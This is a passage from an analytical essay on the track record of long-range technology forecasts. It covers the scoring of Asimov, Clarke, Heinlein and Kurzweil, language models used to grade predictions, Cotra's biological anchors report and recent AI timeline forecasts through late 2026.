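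Some of the doubtful entries count against Clarke. Arb excluded fiction, but it scored as a failed prediction the statement that Halley Archer, apparently an invented patient in a nonfiction book, "began antideath hormone therapy in 2002, at 92". It also scored some "may" statements as failures, such as a suggestion that nearly all freight may one day go by air. Removing every weak entry would probably lower Clarke's hit rate, but by less than Luu's examples suggest.

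Luu's other objection was that Karnofsky had dropped the "ambiguous or near miss" class, although a near miss is still a miss. The effect is easy to work out from the counts:

| Writer | Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | Class left out | Class counted as wrong | Class counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
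| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions and counts near misses as wrong. His rule would give a figure between the first two percentages, but the exact figure isn't available because Arb put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one class. Luu wrote that even with near misses counted as wrong, the three writers did significantly better than the futurists in his own sample.

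### Kurzweil, scored by volunteers

Kurzweil is the only futurist both sides discuss in detail. Karnofsky relied on two assessments, organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, of predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers rate 172 predictions Kurzweil made about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Among his nine direct volunteers, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, 30% were. Kurzweil had scored himself at 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

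In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions about 2019 and 34 raters. The results were much worse. About 12% of the ratings were "true", another 12% were "weakly true", and just over half were "false". All the raters agreed on only five predictions, most of them about virtual reality, and judged all five false. The prediction with the best average rating was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

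Luu pointed out that the 12% is a share of ratings, not of predictions. If raters disagree, a tenth of the ratings can be "true" without any single prediction being clearly true. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to 1, which would make about 3% of the predictions correct.

One LessWrong reader then removed nine raters who had skipped many questions and tried several ways of combining the rest:

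| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Number of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Mean rating below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The most common rating for one forecast, about cochlear implants, was "true", but the mean was about 2.5 because many raters chose "weakly false" or "false". The raters probably disagreed about what "widely used" meant. The reader thought that requiring a mean below 1.5 gave too much weight to a few people who misread a prediction or had their facts wrong.

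Luu was right that the 12% did not measure what Karnofsky took it to measure, but his own 3% is also flawed, because averaging pulls predictions away from both ends of the scale. By Luu's count, only 32 of the 105 averages (30%) round to "false", although just over half of all the ratings were "false". The median and the most common rating are better summaries, and they give 6% and 13%. Either is a poor result for a 20-year horizon. Karnofsky acknowledged that this set was much worse than the first, and he placed Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine".

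Luu also distrusted the raters, many of whom came from LessWrong. As evidence of the forum's standards, Luu cited a comment there, describing it as popular but obviously wrong. Readers tracked it down and found that it had five upvotes and was not obviously wrong. They also noted that nearly half of Armstrong's raters had given their names, so anyone could judge them individually by what they had written.

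### Readers rescore Heinlein

Arb offered to pay for corrections, and a reader commenting on Karnofsky's post challenged three of its scores for Heinlein, all for predictions from 1949. One was that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass travel. The reader thought it was right because Sputnik flew eight years later. He then found his own copy of the essay, in which the passage is about a couple discussing an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, and conceded that this favoured Arb's interpretation.

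The second prediction was that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it correct because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. Arb agreed that this was a mistake and changed the score to ambiguous, though the reader wanted it marked wrong. The third prediction was that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb's data collector thought this meant cheap travel for ordinary customers, while the reader thought it meant that the technology would be ready once someone paid for it. They did not agree.

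If the reader had won all three arguments, Heinlein would have gained two hits and lost one, a net change of one in sixty that would move his hit rate by less than two percentage points. Other corrections also went in both directions. After a reader asked about the context, Arb withdrew a score for Asimov's forecast of space cities within ten years, and it refused to give Asimov partial credit for 3D television. These disputes show that individual scores are unreliable, but they don't show that Arb favoured the writers.

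### Where the differences come from

Arb found an overall hit rate of 44% for the three writers, and Luu found 7% for Kurzweil. The near-miss rule explains only a small part of this gap, because counting every prediction Arb classed as ambiguous as wrong lowers its figure to 37%. The remaining 30 points come from differences in the sample and the judges.

The choice of people probably explains part of the gap. It clearly matters within Arb's data, where the same team scored everyone by the same rule and Asimov beat Heinlein by 12 points overall and by 42 on difficult predictions. Luu did not rescore the three writers by his own strict reading, but he wrote that he would have declined to rate many of the predictions that Arb marked as right and would have marked quite a few others wrong. That would presumably have narrowed the gap. Nobody has scored both groups from scratch by one rule, so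 it is impossible to say how much of the gap would remain.

The raters' judgement also affects the result. Armstrong's two groups of volunteers used the same scale on the same set of predictions, but their results differed by 12 points. Some of that difference could be due to which predictions each volunteer chose to rate. The rest comes from how they read the predictions and what they knew about technology in 2009.

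The disagreement between "fine" and "quite bad" is partly about which standard to apply. Luu wanted predictions precise enough to act on, and very few were. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything interesting about the next 30 or 50 years that had a reasonable chance of being right. Asimov could, at least about technology. Heinlein largely could not, and Clarke's results depend heavily on how much credit vague statements get.

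### Scoring with language models

Scoring predictions by hand is slow, which is one reason so few futurists have a record that anyone can check. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether a language model could find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already covered. Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 15, of which 10 matched Arb's, and 7 of those 10 got the same score. It missed two predictions about birth rates and policies to lower them, one about a space station, and one about a return to the Moon "in force". Spicer suspects that the model classed the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar predictions about space.

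Across runs on the same article, GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions, and the reasoning model o1 found 12 to 17. The models tended to score more harshly than Arb, so Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring their scores closer to Arb's. The 7 out of 10 partly reflects that tuning, and it comes from one run on one article. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the inconsistency may well be smaller now. But agreement with Arb is a limited test because Arb's own scores are in dispute. A model could be more useful for scoring both Arb's writers and Luu's futurists by one fixed rule, which would show how much of the gap is due to the sample.

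A later project used a language model to grade predictions on a much larger scale. *Hall of Fame*, a page on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website, ranks people who commented on the technology forum Hacker News in December 2015. The model graded how well each comment had predicted the next ten years, and the top commenter averaged an A− over 25 grades. One A+ comment predicted that the programming language Go would eventually add a missing feature. These people were discussing tools they knew well, as Luu recommends, but the list can't show whether such people are usually right, because it selects them for having been right. Cowen had warned against this kind of selection.

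## What the record implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Readers often replied that nobody can say anything useful about events so far off, so he commissioned the study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. His main concern is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An *AI timeline forecast* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect.

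### From science fiction writers to AI forecasters

The argument from the old writers to today's forecasts has three steps:

1. People who guessed casually about technology 30 or more years ahead got a fair share of non-obvious predictions right.
2. People who forecast transformative AI today work much harder at it. They have surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. They have generally trained in calibration, and they state probabilities.
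3. Their forecasts would deserve serious attention even if they were no better than the old guesses, with a hit rate of perhaps 50% on hard questions.

Luu rejects using the old hit rates to support new forecasts. Arb had noted that the writers were usually very vague and almost never predicted that a technology would pass a given measure by a given year. Vague predictions can come true in many ways, so their hit rate doesn't show how likely a precise one is to come true. The problem is worse for forecasts that give dates. Karnofsky, for example, summarised one AI report as giving transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Nobody can judge whether those numbers are right from a 44% hit rate for three novelists. That rate supports only the weaker claim that some people who thought about technology got non-obvious things right decades ahead.

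The effective bar is also lower than 50%. Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts may be as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's, and that this is reason enough to take them seriously. Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions and Heinlein on 6%, so someone who thought each comparison equally likely would expect a hit rate of about 27%. Even a much smaller chance of an event as large as transformative AI might justify some attention, so the exact hit rate hardly matters to the conclusion.

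But a reader who applied Karnofsky's standard would also have had to take other dramatic forecasts seriously, such as those of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom Luu cites. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Readers have to examine the arguments for each forecast to tell such cases apart, and the track record of other forecasters is a poor substitute.

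It is also unclear whether more work produces better long-range forecasts. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's argument, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that today's AI forecasts would turn out somewhat worse than the novelists'. He thought they should be compared with forecasts from think tanks and consultancies, whose authors want to look respectable as well as be accurate. His example was an Open Philanthropy page on nanotechnology that opens with a US government definition and relies on reports from official bodies. Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy seemed to care little about respectability, given how strange some of its topics are, and that the novelists were strongly biased towards being entertaining.

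The older studies give Wentworth some support. Gordon and Helmer's four-round study had one of the lowest hit rates that Mullins found, and Kahn and Wiener, after five years of work, did about as well as the novelists. The questions and scoring rules differed too much to compare the results properly, but nothing in them suggests that effort helped much.

Stating probabilities lets later scorers check calibration without arguing about what "very likely" meant. Luu thinks stating them improves accuracy only when they come from an understanding of the data, and he calls a number added at the end of a weak analysis "window dressing".

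### The biological anchors report

Luu's main example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had summarised. Cotra measured progress by the amount of computation used to train an AI model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. To guess how much a transformative model would need, she used comparisons with biology, the "biological anchors" of the report's title. One was the computing capacity of the human brain, and another was all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them. Then she projected how fast companies' spending would rise, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her forecast was the date when the available computation would reach the requirement.

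Luu, drawing partly on the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that most of the result depended on the price of computation, and that Cotra, who was not an expert in semiconductors, had picked the future trend "from thin air". The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with no further improvement in hardware, and 88% with unlimited free computation.

In the first version of his post, Luu misread how sensitive the model was to hardware, writing that a sixfold improvement was enough to raise the chance from 34% to 52%. A commenter on LessWrong, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out that the improvement was 144 times six, or nearly a thousandfold. Getting from 52% to 78% took a further ten-thousandfold improvement, so each tenfold improvement added only about six percentage points. The commenter thought that the wide range of dates came mainly from uncertainty about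 how much computation training would need, and that physics and past trends limited the guesses about hardware. Luu corrected the post and called the mistake "a fairly major error", but he did not think it changed his conclusion.

By 2026 it was possible to check Cotra's assumptions. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews John Crox's comparison of them with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computation, the variable that worried Luu. But she had badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting their efficiency to grow by 30% a year when it grew by about 200%. Overall, the effective supply of computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

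The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. Alexander estimates that growth by a factor of about a trillion is still needed, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 at 10.7-fold. Crox got a similar result by putting Epoch's rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

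Cotra had warned readers that she had spent "the least time" on algorithms. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed for a fixed standard of image recognition had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and her rate of 30% a year means a halving about every 32 months. Epoch measured a halving in less than eight. The paper's rate was already too slow for AI at the frontier, and she doubled the error by assuming about half that rate.

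So Luu and nostalgebraist were right that a long and careful report could depend on a number with little evidence for it, although they mostly worried about the wrong number. Luu had also accused Karnofsky of rounding the evidence in favour of early AI, but this error made the forecast date later. The model's forecast was also overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener's had been. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out that the model treated important rates as single fixed values, which was the likely cause.

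Nobody can score Cotra's headline date yet, because transformative AI has not arrived. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. According to a recollection posted as a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years, and two of its reports other than Cotra's pointed to significantly later and significantly earlier dates.

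Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s. Alexander replies that no such approach has appeared and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, but he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation AI would need.

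In a later LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky said that "I don't know" would have been a better answer than Cotra's, and that he had called her dates too late only because people pressed him for a direction. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's public remarks had implied a date around 2028 to 2030. If AI able to destroy humanity comes after 2037, the critic argued, those remarks will have been less accurate than Cotra's forecast. This seems fair, since hinting at a date instead of publishing one should not earn a forecaster a better score.

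### What researchers expected in the 1960s and 1970s

Unlike Cotra's date, which now looks too late, the famous early forecasts of AI were far too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates that line to 1960, though other writers often date it to 1965.

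The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosive development of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

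Muehlhauser found that optimism about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated it. Simon thought machines would be technically capable of doing all the work people do, but he also predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon may have meant it, though, because his prediction about comparative advantage concerned who would do the work, and people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines are also able to do.

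The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied saying it. The same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and reported that a robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Other experts were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky bet at a 1961 panel discussion that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in a report for RAND, and Muehlhauser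 thinks Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with the sceptics after 40 hours of study at the time, but he admits that he can't read Dreyfus without hindsight.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a survey from 1972, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

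| Answer | Share | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | by 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

Only about a quarter of respondents shared the famous optimists' view, and the largest group expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Someone who answered "50 years" would count as correct under Mullins's rule if it arrives by 2037. But the survey came late in the period of high hopes, when some researchers had already learned how hard the problem was, so it may understate the optimism of 1960. Minsky and Simon were probably more hopeful than most of their colleagues, and people with bold expectations had more reason to publish them. Only five of the 65 published forecasts in one later collection date from before 1971, too few to show that AI experts as a group tend to exaggerate.

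### How recent forecasts have fared

Over the last two years the usual error has been to expect too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and other people's with 18 months of results. Some of the clearest cases are these:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
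| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

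Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

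Not all AI progress has come earlier than forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, described very fast progress, and events have moved at 70 to 90% of that pace. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The lack of large effects matters because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which high test scores don't guarantee.

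An older set of forecasts gives a more mixed result. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* found slight evidence that AI researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. Text generation and coding advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

The recent misses are less independent than they look. Todd writes that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, one surprise about one trend accounts for many of the errors in the table. Scores over a year or two show who read the current trend correctly, but they provide little evidence about how long it will last, which a forecast for 2050 depends on. In 1969, a check of aviation forecasts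 would probably have favoured the people who expected speeds to keep rising, but speeds stopped rising soon afterwards.

The direction of past errors is also a poor guide to the direction of future ones. Simon, Good and Minsky expected AI too soon, but most forecasters of the last few years underestimated it. Discounting every bold claim about AI because of the errors of the 1960s would have made forecasts in 2025 worse.

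### The present range of dates

In early 2026 most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Later dates came mainly from people who expected the current approach to AI to fail. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) is at the early end of that range. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

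The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times in a year. Hopes that advanced AI would arrive very early faded during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the Hell Happened with AGI Timelines* explains that training on mathematics and code had not carried over to messier tasks as people in the industry had hoped. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August, three months before the sharp revision.

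Its main cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and a guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They say their model failed to predict this, and they are not sure why.

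Like Cotra's report, this forecast depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2, and much of the reason for the November revision would disappear. Several of the group's simpler extrapolations also give 2027 or 2028, but some start from the same estimate. Unlike most long-range forecasts, this one will be easy to check soon, since its main dates fall within about a year.
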